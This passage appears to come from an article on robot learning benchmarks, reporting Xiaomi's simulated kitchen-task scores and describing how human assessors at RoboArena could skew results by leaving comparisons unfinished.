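Success in unfamiliar places is the best measure of how well a robot's skills transfer. Xiaomi's model completed 80% of simple kitchen tasks in a simulated test, but only 32% of longer tasks that combined skills in ways it had not practised. The previous best on the longer tasks was 15%. Further improvement on them would be better evidence about general-purpose robots than another record funding round.

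Such tests are expensive to run on real robots, and companies can game them. The newsletter article *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*, from It Can Think, describes a problem at RoboArena, where volunteers compare pairs of robot models. Some teams that volunteered as assessors often left assigned comparisons unfinished, which could have let them omit results they disliked. The results would be much harder to manipulate if independent testers chose the rooms and objects and published every attempt.
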